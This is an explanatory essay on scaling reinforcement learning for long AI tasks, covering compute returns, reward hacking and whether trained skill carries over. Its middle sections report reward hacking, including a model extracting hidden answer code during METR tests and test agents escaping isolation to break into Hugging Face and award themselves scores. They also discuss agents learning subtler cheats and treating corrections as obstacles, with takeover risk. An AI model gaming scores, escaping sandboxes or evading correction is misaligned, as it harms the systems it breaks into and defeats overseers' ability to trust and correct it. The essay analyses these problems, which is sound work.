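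The shortage of information that Ord connects with the shallow slope can't explain it if the shortage is constant. If reinforcement learning needed 10,000 times as much computing as another method for every result, its line on a logarithmic chart would be further to the right but just as steep. Attempts that get longer during training could explain the shallow slope. If their length grows in proportion to the number of updates so far, total computing grows with the square of the number of updates. Using 100 times the computing would then allow only ten times as many updates, which would halve the slope. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers did get much longer as it trained, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether o1's did too.

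If Ord's figure is right, the computing needed for reinforcement learning matters much more now than it did at first, when it was a tiny share of the training total. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip), or 3.75% of the computing used for pre-training, according to Khatri and colleagues. When the share is around 1%, a developer can do ten times as much reinforcement learning and raise total computing by only about 9%. In July 2025, however, a chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had used about as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. From that point, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and later ones multiply it by nearly ten.

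Ord also estimates that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. This estimate is much weaker because it combines his ratio with other researchers' estimates of how inference compares with pre-training, and errors in each multiply.

### Epoch AI's answer

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, replied to Ord in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026). The reply agrees that more inference is often the cheaper option for tasks a model can already solve by thinking longer. But it recommends treating the 10,000-fold figure "with a grain of salt", because Ord took his slopes from a few points on charts without numbers on the computing axis. The missing numbers are the weakest part of this objection, because *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the paper version Ord wrote in November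 2025, includes a copy of the o1 charts with relative numbers, which confirm the hundredfold range. The data still come from one company and, for the training curves, one mathematics competition.

Epoch's stronger objection is that better training methods can make the slope steeper. In one published comparison, a newer method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. That comparison used far less compute than o1 or o3, but the same improvement at OpenAI's scale would close the whole gap that Ord measured. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small part of the cost.

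Inference also keeps getting cheaper. Epoch estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score around 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

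Falling token prices also make each training attempt cheaper. But developers who want to push a model past its current limits have to train it on tasks that have only just become possible, and these tend to need the most tokens. Developers may therefore spend the savings on longer episodes.

### Fitted curves and their ceilings

The best public measurements come from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to test how different training choices affect the returns, mostly on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They found that the pass rate $R_C$ after an amount of computing $C$ fits an S-shaped curve:

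$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start and $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed to get halfway from $R_0$ to $A$, and $B$ controls how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose the pass rate starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, $B$ is 2, and the halfway point is at 3,000 GPU-hours. The pass rate is then 40% after 3,000 GPU-hours, 52% after 6,000, 57.6% after 12,000 and 59.4% after 24,000. The first doubling adds 12 points and the third adds less than 2. On a logarithmic chart, the middle of such a curve looks almost straight, which is how Ord interpreted OpenAI's lines. A slope measured there is of little use for predicting the gains from further training.

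Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training for a model with 8 billion parameters, then continued training to 100,000 GPU-hours. The pass rate closely followed the curve's prediction.

The choice of formula for turning rewards into updates, larger batches of attempts and a larger model all raised the ceiling. The larger model overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the computing. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in one comparison. Other choices, such as how to normalise the advantages, mostly changed how quickly training approached the ceiling. But these effects depend on the rest of the set-up. Once the researchers had combined the best choices, undoing any one of them made little difference to the ceiling.

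The test of answer length is the most relevant to long tasks. Allowing answers of up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling on performance. The longer limit was better only with enough computing, and a developer who stopped training early would have concluded that the shorter limit was better.

The ceiling applies to one model, one method and one set of problems, not to reinforcement learning in general. A bigger model or harder problems would have a different curve. The good fit doesn't guarantee similar results on long projects, because Khatri and colleagues tested new problems of the same kind as the training ones and left multi-turn agent tasks for future work.

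More recent studies suggest that returns are predictable in some other settings, but not all. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents at Google DeepMind on two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. Average scores were hard to predict, so the researchers compared agents level by level and gave them Elo ratings. Each tenfold increase in computing added about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, so an agent trained with ten times as much computing as another would outscore it on nearly 80% of levels. The trend held at up to 100 times the computing used to find it. But the best network size for Craftax did not always grow with the computing budget, and Zheng and colleagues doubt that every environment has a scaling law.

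Reinforcement learning also uses computing that could go to pre-training. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained models on human chess games and then improved them with reinforcement learning. Longer pre-training kept raising pass@k (the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct) for large $k$, so shortening it to allow more reinforcement learning could narrow the range of problems a model can solve.

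### One result a month

More computing power can't always make an episode finish sooner. If a project takes a month, each copy of the model produces one result a month. Ord quotes the software engineer Steve Newman: "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress."

A developer can run 10,000 copies of a model at once and get 10,000 results a month, which makes a first success more likely. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a single copy would take about 83 years on average to succeed, while 10,000 copies would produce about ten successes in the first month. More results also make each update less noisy.

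But copies can't replace a sequence of updates, in which the model tries something, learns from it and then tries something better. Khatri and colleagues' longest run made 7,400 updates. If each update had to wait for a new set of month-long attempts, the run would take more than 600 years, however many copies the developer used. Their method lets training run up to eight updates ahead of the policy that produced the attempts, which would cut the time to about 77 years.

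Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, measured how to divide a fixed number of attempts between copies and updates. The number of attempts is

$$C = B_p \times n \times M,$$

where $B_p$ is the number of problems in each update, $n$ is the number of parallel attempts at each problem and $M$ is the number of updates. With a larger budget it was worth raising $n$, but only up to a point. In one set of experiments, 512 attempts per problem did best at high budgets, and going as high as 2,048 brought no further improvement. On hard problems, extra attempts mainly helped the model find rare successes, and the benefit levelled off sooner. Cheng and colleagues conclude that parallel attempts and successive updates are not interchangeable. These were short mathematics problems, but the same trade-off would be far more restrictive for month-long projects, where $M$ might be only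 12 in a year.

Reusing old attempts would reduce the need for new ones, and earlier game-playing programs did this routinely. But language models are much more sensitive to outdated data. According to Millidge, their performance can level off or collapse if they train on attempts from even a moderately outdated policy.

The 600-year estimate may be too pessimistic, for two reasons. A model may need far fewer updates, and Millidge says that as few as ten can produce strong gains. Models also often work faster than people. If a model could do a person's month of work in a day, 7,400 updates would take about 20 years, or two and a half years with the eight-update allowance. That speedup is possible in software, where the model can run everything on a computer, but not in growing cells, testing a drug or finding out whether customers renew a contract, because a faster model would have to wait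 just as long for the result.

A developer also has to pay to run the copies. Most of Khatri and colleagues' experiments used 768 attempts per update. At that rate, 7,400 updates would need about 5.7 million attempts. If each attempt took a million tokens, the total would cost about $280 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price of around $50 per million tokens. If each took 100 million tokens, as a month-long project might, the total would be about $28 billion. A developer would pay less than the public price to run its own model, but it would also have to pay for the updates and for any laboratory, factory or staff that the project needed.

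## When the reward does not measure what was wanted

A developer who can pay for millions of long attempts will get a model that is very good at whatever the score measures. The argument for outcome rewards depends on the score measuring what the developer wanted. This is harder to ensure as training gets stronger and episodes get longer, because both give the model more chances for *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score in a way the developer did not intend.

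### The boat that never finished the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early case in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the goal to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

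OpenAI had included the game in a benchmark of racing ability. The agent never completed the course, but anyone who saw only the scores would have concluded that it raced better than people.

The targets work like the intermediate rewards in Dota 2. DeepMind (2020) notes that such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are *potential-based*. In a potential-based scheme, the designer assigns a value to every situation and rewards the agent at each step by the change in value. Without discounting, a boat that gains three points on one half of a circle loses them on the other half, so circling adds nothing to its total. Potential-based rewards would have fixed the lagoon problem, but the designer would still have to write a reward for the final result, which DeepMind notes can also be difficult.

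### Why stronger training and longer episodes make it worse

Suppose a repair agent nearly always tries to fix the bug, and passes the tests 40% of the time. Once in 100,000 attempts, it writes code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers, which passes 95% of the time. In a training run of 10,000 attempts, this trick has about a 10% chance of appearing. In a run of 5.7 million attempts, it will appear about 57 times, and each pass will earn the full reward of 1. The trick's average reward is about 0.55 above the agent's overall average, while honest repair's is about equal to it, so training will tend to make the trick more common.

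Longer episodes add to the problem because they contain more actions, any of which might reveal a flaw in the scoring. If the chance is one in 10,000 per action, the chance of revealing the flaw is 1% in an episode of 100 actions and 86% in one of 20,000.

Honest success also gets rarer as tasks get longer, while a trick may take the same few steps. Suppose a model gets each step right 80% of the time, and in 1% of its attempts it uses a trick that works 95% of the time. Tricks then make up 45% of its passing attempts on a 20-step task and nearly 99% on a 40-step task.

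*Defining and characterizing reward gaming* (2022) shows that such gaps are very hard to rule out altogether. It calls a substitute reward "unhackable" if raising its average never lowers the average of the true reward. If policies can choose actions at random, a substitute is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant.

A reward can rank every outcome correctly and still favor the worse policy. Suppose a clean fix is worth 6 and scores 10, a clumsy fix is worth 5 and scores 1, and a broken program is worth 0 and scores 0. A policy that always produces the clumsy fix has an average worth of 5 and an average score of 1. A policy that produces the clean fix half the time and breaks the program the other half has an average worth of only 3 but an average score of 5.

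The theorem shows that a change to the policy can raise the score and still be harmful, but not that training will lead to such a change or stop there. In this example, a policy whose score keeps improving will eventually produce the clean fix every time.

### Three answers from one set of tests

METR (2026) found reward hacking when it measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

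The result depends heavily on what METR does with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure could understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR believed, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

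These were tests, so the scores didn't change the model. But a developer who trains on similar tasks has to make the same decision about every attempt, and training reinforces any cheating that goes undetected. The tests don't show how much of Sol's cheating came from reinforcement learning, and METR notes that the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

### The Hugging Face incident

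In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped from an environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation in August, and Patel (2026) discussed it with one of its three authors in *Ajeya Cotra*. METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. It judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

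Paul Christiano, an OpenAI Foundation board member since September, gave a fuller account in a November lecture. According to El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), he said the agents had found that cheating was the quickest way to complete their tasks and that they would be penalised if the evaluators noticed. He said that in less than a week they had taken control of parts of OpenAI's systems and were giving themselves high scores.

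METR's judgement suggests that the agents were pursuing the score itself. Knowing the details of the scoring program helps an agent get a high score on every task and avoid getting caught, but it is of little use for solving the tasks.

As with METR's tests of Sol, the incident happened during an evaluation, so the agents could not have learned the behaviour from the scores they were trying to get. It may have come from earlier reinforcement learning, from the instructions or from what the base model had learned about hacking.

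### Rubrics, judges and ratings

A test suite has flaws, but a developer can at least run it. Nobody can run a market analysis or a legal brief. For work like this, developers can use human ratings, a model that acts as a judge, or a *rubric*, which is a written list of criteria. If criterion $i$ has weight $w_i$, and the judge sets $c_i$ to 1 if the work meets it and 0 if not, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

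A rubric for a legal brief might give one point each for citing the right statute, stating the deadline and answering the main counterargument, and five points for a sound legal argument. These scores are more informative than a single pass-or-fail grade, and the rubric splits the judge's work into easier parts. But a judge who can't tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one will give the five points to both. The designer could drop the criterion for a sound argument, but then the rubric would no longer measure the most important part of the brief.

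So rubrics and judges have the same limit as preference rankings. Training can average out a judge's scattered mistakes but not its consistent ones. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this point about human ratings (quoted in Willison, 2024). He called the reward model "just a vibe check" that predicts what people will like, and said that training against it for too long teaches a model to game it.

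A simple example shows how more optimisation can stop helping. Suppose a model writes $n$ answers and a judge picks the best. In 99% of cases, the answer is honest, its quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the judge scores it accurately. The other 1% of answers are worthless but fool the judge into giving them a perfect score. The average true quality of the chosen answer is then

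$$0.99^n \times \frac{n}{n+1},$$

where the first factor is the chance that none of the answers fools the judge, and the second is the average quality of the best of $n$ honest answers.

| Answers to choose from | Average score from the judge | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 64 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

True quality peaks when the judge chooses among about ten answers, then falls as the number grows, while the judge's score keeps rising. The judge's scores don't show the peak, so the developer needs another way to measure quality. The peak comes later with a judge that is harder to exploit. WebGPT's reward model, for example, was still useful for choosing among 64 answers.

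A judge that grades every step correctly can also provide a poor training signal. In Fu and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, rewarding logically correct steps did worse than rewarding only the final answer. Correct reasoning is easier to recognise than useful reasoning, and a policy trained to produce correct steps may not learn much about which steps are useful.

### Byrnes's criticism of Silver and Sutton

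Silver and Sutton hope to avoid the limits of human judges by rewarding agents for the measurable consequences of their actions. A network would choose and combine the measurements to suit the user. Steven Byrnes, who has worked for years on aligning reinforcement-learning agents, thinks this approach would be dangerous in a very capable agent.

He argues that if an agent's reward depends on its user's heart rate, sleep and step count, a powerful enough agent could do best by forcing the user to exercise forever, on pain of death. He expects similar trouble from other measurements, such as profits or exam results. He thinks a network that mixes 100 of them would only be choosing among bad rewards.

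Silver suggested in a podcast that human feedback would help, because an agent that made too many paperclips would notice that people were distressed and change its behaviour. Byrnes replies that adding a constraint pushes the agent towards the nearest strategy that the constraint doesn't cover. If the reward falls whenever people show distress, for example, the agent could stop them from showing it.

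Developers currently deal with reward hacking by watching for bad behaviour and then changing the reward or the environment. Byrnes agrees that this works for cases like CoastRunners. He expects it to fail once an agent can plan well enough to treat the developers' corrections as an obstacle, because the agent could then behave well until they could no longer correct it. Rewarding only the next hour's results would reduce this danger, but the agent would lose the ability to make long-term plans, and that ability is much of the reason for training on long tasks.

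Byrnes also describes *goal misgeneralisation*, a problem that a perfect reward wouldn't solve. Many agents choose plans using a learned value function, which is reliable only in situations similar to those in training. An agent can therefore pursue something different from its reward when it comes up with a new kind of plan. People do this when they refuse an addictive drug that they know would feel very good.

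The weakest part of Byrnes's criticism is his claim that every reward in Silver and Sutton's scheme would lead to disaster. He supports it with examples rather than a proof, and the examples involve an agent that can overpower its user. A fitness program that can only send messages can't do that. He also thinks a safe reward probably exists, because some people are both very capable and kind, but he says nobody knows how to write one.

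He acknowledges that his criticism applies less to today's language models, because they get most of their behaviour from imitating human text. It will apply more if reinforcement learning becomes the main source of a model's knowledge and behaviour, as Silver and Sutton want.

### Christiano's lecture

Christiano's November lecture applied a similar argument to language models. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings. According to a summary by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that republished the lecture, he thinks current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalties don't reliably stop this, because a model sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly instead.

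The effect of penalties depends on which cheats the developer can catch. Suppose a model gets 1 for a pass, 0 for an honest failure and −1 if the developer catches it cheating. An obvious cheat is always caught, so it earns −1. A subtle cheat is caught 20% of the time and passes otherwise, so it earns $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ on average. If honest work succeeds 10% of the time, it earns an average of 0.1. Training then removes the obvious cheat but favours the subtle one over honest work, so the developer sees less cheating even if the model is cheating more.

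METR is somewhat reassured that Sol's cheating was visible, because this suggests that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. METR says it could become more concerned if later models show far fewer such faults, since those models may have learned to hide them.

It is less certain that training makes a model aim for a high score. A model that tries to do the task and one that tries to get a high score behave identically wherever the score is accurate, so training on those tasks can't distinguish between them. The score-seeking model does better only on tasks where the scoring is flawed. Christiano's argument is therefore stronger if training includes many such tasks, and developers can weaken it by fixing the flaws early.

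Byrnes, by contrast, thinks agents tend to want the things that usually came just before a reward, rather than the reward signal itself. An agent rewarded whenever somebody presses a button may want the button pressed but have no interest in tampering with the wire behind it. This may not make the agent any safer, because it could still try to seize the button.

Christiano fears that a failure like the Hugging Face incident would be irreversible with much more capable models, which might treat people as the main obstacle to a high score. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if companies develop AI as fast as they can. He expects companies to go more slowly, which would lower the chance, and says any such number is a subjective opinion.

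*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) also suggests milder possibilities: a model might get its high score and have no further interest in control, the risks might deter it, or people might notice the problem while they could still reverse it. The July incident doesn't settle which is most likely, because the agents OpenAI regained control from were much weaker than the ones Christiano has in mind.

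### Better graders, several checks and formal proof

The most direct response is to improve the grading. Developers can repair a test suite after each exploit, and give a judge more time, tools and information than the model it is judging. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacks to help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. He told BetaKit that training on human feedback is "extremely difficult to scale" and will probably break down eventually (*Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*).

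Using several different checks should also help. If three checks each miss 10% of cheats and their mistakes are independent, one cheat in 1,000 gets past all of them. But three copies of the same model may all miss the same 10%. Even with independent checks, training reinforces whichever cheats get through, so the proportion that the checks miss will tend to grow.

One way to limit this is to keep some checks out of the reward. Training puts no direct pressure on a model to fool a check that never affects its reward, so the check can show when the reward and the quality of the work start to diverge. Likewise, METR praises OpenAI for avoiding training against its models' written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on a model to hide its intentions there. The protection is weaker if developers keep changing the training until the check looks good, because they are then selecting for models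 that pass it.

Formal proof is the strongest check available for some tasks. A proof checker can confirm that a program has a stated property, such as never sending a customer's password over the network, just as Lean can confirm a theorem. The researcher David Dalrymple used to focus on this kind of verification but has moved to a different approach to alignment. He still considers proofs and proof-checking tools essential, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026).

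A proof shows that a program has a stated property, but a person still has to state the right one. A program proved never to send passwords could still delete them. Software engineers can often add the missing property once they notice it, but nobody knows how to write all the properties that a market analysis or a research plan should have in a form that a proof checker could use.

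## Whether trained skill carries over to long real-world work

Developers can't give a model much practice at month-long projects, and for most of them they have no program that can grade the result. For reinforcement learning to make a model better than people at this work, the model has to learn on tasks that take minutes or hours and have checkable answers, then apply what it learned to work that takes weeks and has no answer key.

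A task's length and the difficulty of judging its result are separate obstacles. A mathematical proof can take weeks to find, but a computer can check it. Deciding which of two experiments to run may take ten minutes, but nobody can tell whether the decision was right until much later, if at all. A month-long research project usually presents both obstacles.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known evidence that skill carries over to longer tasks is METR's series of time horizons. METR times people with the relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the time a person needs strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

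$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}.$$

Here $p(t)$ is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and $b$ controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. These imply that $b$ is about 0.58. On the same curve, the model would reach 95% success only on tasks of about two minutes, and would have an 11% chance of completing a task that takes a person 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. The 11% figure extrapolates far beyond what METR had tested. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus argues that 50% is a low bar and that nobody has published the curves for 95% or 99%, which are closer to what an employer would expect.

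The 50% horizon has still grown impressively, from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). That is a 180-fold increase in just under three years, or a doubling about every five months.

This growth shows transfer only if the models trained on shorter tasks than the ones they can now complete. AI companies rarely publish the length of their training episodes, so some of the increase could come from training on longer tasks. But METR's original account of the failures gives some reason to expect transfer. METR found that agents seemed to fail more often because they couldn't string many steps together than because they lacked the knowledge for a single step. If so, making each step more reliable would let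 a model finish longer tasks, even if its training tasks stayed the same length.

The latest values are also very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and left few to show where it starts to fail. (For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from 11 to more than 270 hours depending on how METR counted cheating.)

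The human times add more uncertainty. METR averages the times of the people who succeeded at a task and treats the result as exact, although some tasks have few successful attempts and others have only an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with these uncertainties included. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. It would hardly affect the doubling time, because changing every horizon by the same factor leaves the growth rate the same. Every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

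The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short, and recent models would have improved more than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

### Tasks that need judgement

The long tasks in METR's original set are still much tidier than most long jobs. *Against the METR graph*, by Nathan Witkin, quotes METR's own list of the differences: a program can score every task, no task involves working with or against other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. Lee points out that people at work may not know at the start what needs doing, and may disagree at the end about whether it was done well.

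METR tried to address this in November 2026 by adding open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than the original ones. It found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates publicly available models on work relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review report on METR's update.

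The models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. That result is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same staff would consider a person's first design useful, but it fits the idea that training on checkable answers carries over better to longer tasks than to vaguer ones.

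Agents also have trouble with some long tasks that are easy to score. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a METR test from mid-2026 based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The score is the training time, so scoring requires no subjective judgment. METR estimated that human contributors spend about $2,500 of work on each 1% improvement, mostly on ideas that fail. At that rate, $10,000 of work should produce an improvement of about 4%.

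METR gave each of six AI models up to $10,000 for computing and running costs to speed up a training run. The test was hard because human contestants had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two. The best two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. Agents were better value than people only on small budgets. METR calls the budget at which a person and an agent give equal value the *expenditure horizon*. Its estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300, but it considers its figure for human costs very uncertain.

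### What agents finish inside OpenAI

AI companies can also measure how often their agents succeed at the jobs employees give them. OpenAI first published such figures in September 2026, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, and updated them in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. The figures are estimates of how often an agent finished a task without human help, grouped by how long the task would have taken a person. The success rates below come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The two horizons are rough calculations, made by fitting METR's type of curve through the middle of each group.

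| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, much as it did on METR's tasks, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The agents got much better at long tasks they had usually failed, but they did not become reliable on short ones. The 80% values are less certain because they depend on the curve's shape well below two hours.

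Ramez Naam makes a more detailed comparison in *The Real World vs the Graphs* and concludes that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and about nine minutes inside Google, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's chart and general benchmark scores are 33 times higher than OpenAI's figure and 41 times higher than Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than those estimates predict.

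Part of this gap comes from whose time each side measures. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and Naam notes that an expert in the area could be up to ten times faster. If the companies' estimates assume such an expert, a nine-minute job at Google might count as 90 minutes on METR's scale. The remaining gap would then be about threefold for OpenAI and fourfold for Google. That is a much smaller gap, but it still suggests models do worse on real work than on test tasks of similar length.

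The slower growth is harder to explain away, because a constant difference between the two scales wouldn't affect it. However, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, cites OpenAI's warning that employees may have given agents different work as the models improved. The success rate would understate the models' progress if employees started to hand over harder jobs, and overstate it if they learned to hand over only the jobs that agents do well.

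Success also varies a lot with the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 72% at answering technical questions, but only 29% at building environments for training and testing models and 25% at writing the software that runs finished models. From August to October, the rate was 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure. TechRadar adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

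OpenAI still finds the agents useful. The median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, and more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team for three months to keep the best coding agents. But staff said that the main ideas behind OpenAI's recent models still came mostly from people, and they considered themselves better than the agents at choosing what to research. One staff member who worked on pre-training doubted that this advantage would last long.

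### Training environments

If skill doesn't carry over well enough, developers can train models on more kinds of work. Each kind needs a *training environment*, which consists of tasks, a simulated workplace where the model can act, and a way to score the result. The repair agent's environment was a bug report, a copy of the software project and a set of tests. In an environment for financial modelling, the model might receive a spreadsheet of a company's accounts and a request for a five-year forecast, and be scored by comparing certain cells with a correct version. Somebody has to prepare the accounts, write the request and decide which cells to check.

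Sutskever told Patel that, from what he hears, every AI company has teams that produce new environments. In *Thoughts on AI progress*, Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of outside companies that also make environments, which teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He quotes Millidge, who writes that developers spend billions of dollars on experts, including people with doctorates and medical degrees, to write questions with example answers and reasoning. The example answers and reasoning are demonstrations, which outcome rewards were supposed to make unnecessary.

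AI could eventually build the environments, but evidence from 2026 suggests that people still do much of the difficult work. Building environments was one of the weakest areas for OpenAI's agents. The models METR tested failed completely at designing a useful test, which is a similar task.

Sutskever thinks the choice of training environments helps explain why models do well on tests but make basic mistakes. His example is a model that fixes a bug by introducing a second one, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. Developers want good scores when they release a model, so they take ideas for environments from the tests. This would do little harm if models generalised well, but Sutskever thinks they generalise far worse than people do.

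Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career, and Sutskever said that today's models are like the first student, but to an even greater degree.

Sutskever's analogy is persuasive about what a high test score can hide, but he gave no measurement of how badly models generalise. The uneven results at OpenAI fit his account. They also fit the simpler explanation that monitoring a training run for problems is easier than writing fast, reliable software.

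Other practitioners see more transfer than he does. In Patel's September discussion, Millidge said that reinforcement learning already produces some of the generalisation needed for real work. He therefore thought it unlikely that models would master everything people turn into an environment but never become able to do real work. Schulman was more cautious. He said that each new model amazes people, then starts to seem dumb after about a month of use, as they run into its poor judgement and its inability to check its own work. He said this cycle might continue for some time.

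### Learning on the job

Patel argues in a December 2025 essay that the effort to build training environments is a sign that models lack something important, since people don't rehearse every piece of software before they start a job. If models will soon be able to learn at work as people do, he argues, training them on Excel in advance is pointless, and if they won't, AI that can do most jobs is not close.

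One of Patel's examples comes from a dinner with an AI researcher and a biologist. The biologist's work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher said this was a standard image-recognition problem and it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel argues that it wouldn't be worth the effort, because the model would need to learn how one laboratory prepares its slides, and the biologist would then need another custom model for each new small task. A human assistant picks up hundreds of such skills from a few corrections.

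The weak point in Patel's argument is the assumption that companies would train skills in advance only if models couldn't learn on the job. He accepts that it makes sense to train a model once on tools that nearly everyone uses, such as browsers, because every copy then has the skill. A company might do that even if its models could learn on the job, just as employers prefer applicants who already know Excel. So the existence of training environments for common software is weak evidence that models can't learn at work. The argument is much stronger for skills that only one workplace needs, since there are too many of them for anyone to build an environment for each.

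Training on many environments might also teach a model how to learn. Pre-training offers a precedent. GPT-3 learned to pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although its developers had trained it only to predict text. Patel expects something similar to happen gradually with learning on the job. In 2025 he predicted early versions within a year, but thought matching people could take another five to ten years.

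By November 2026, Patel had changed his mind about the route. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says he expects superintelligence by 2030. He still thinks models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less useful. GPT-6, he says, can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. But he now thinks developers can overcome this limitation by training models to do AI research, and that those models will then find better ways to learn. A year earlier, he had called it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve the problem of how models learn.

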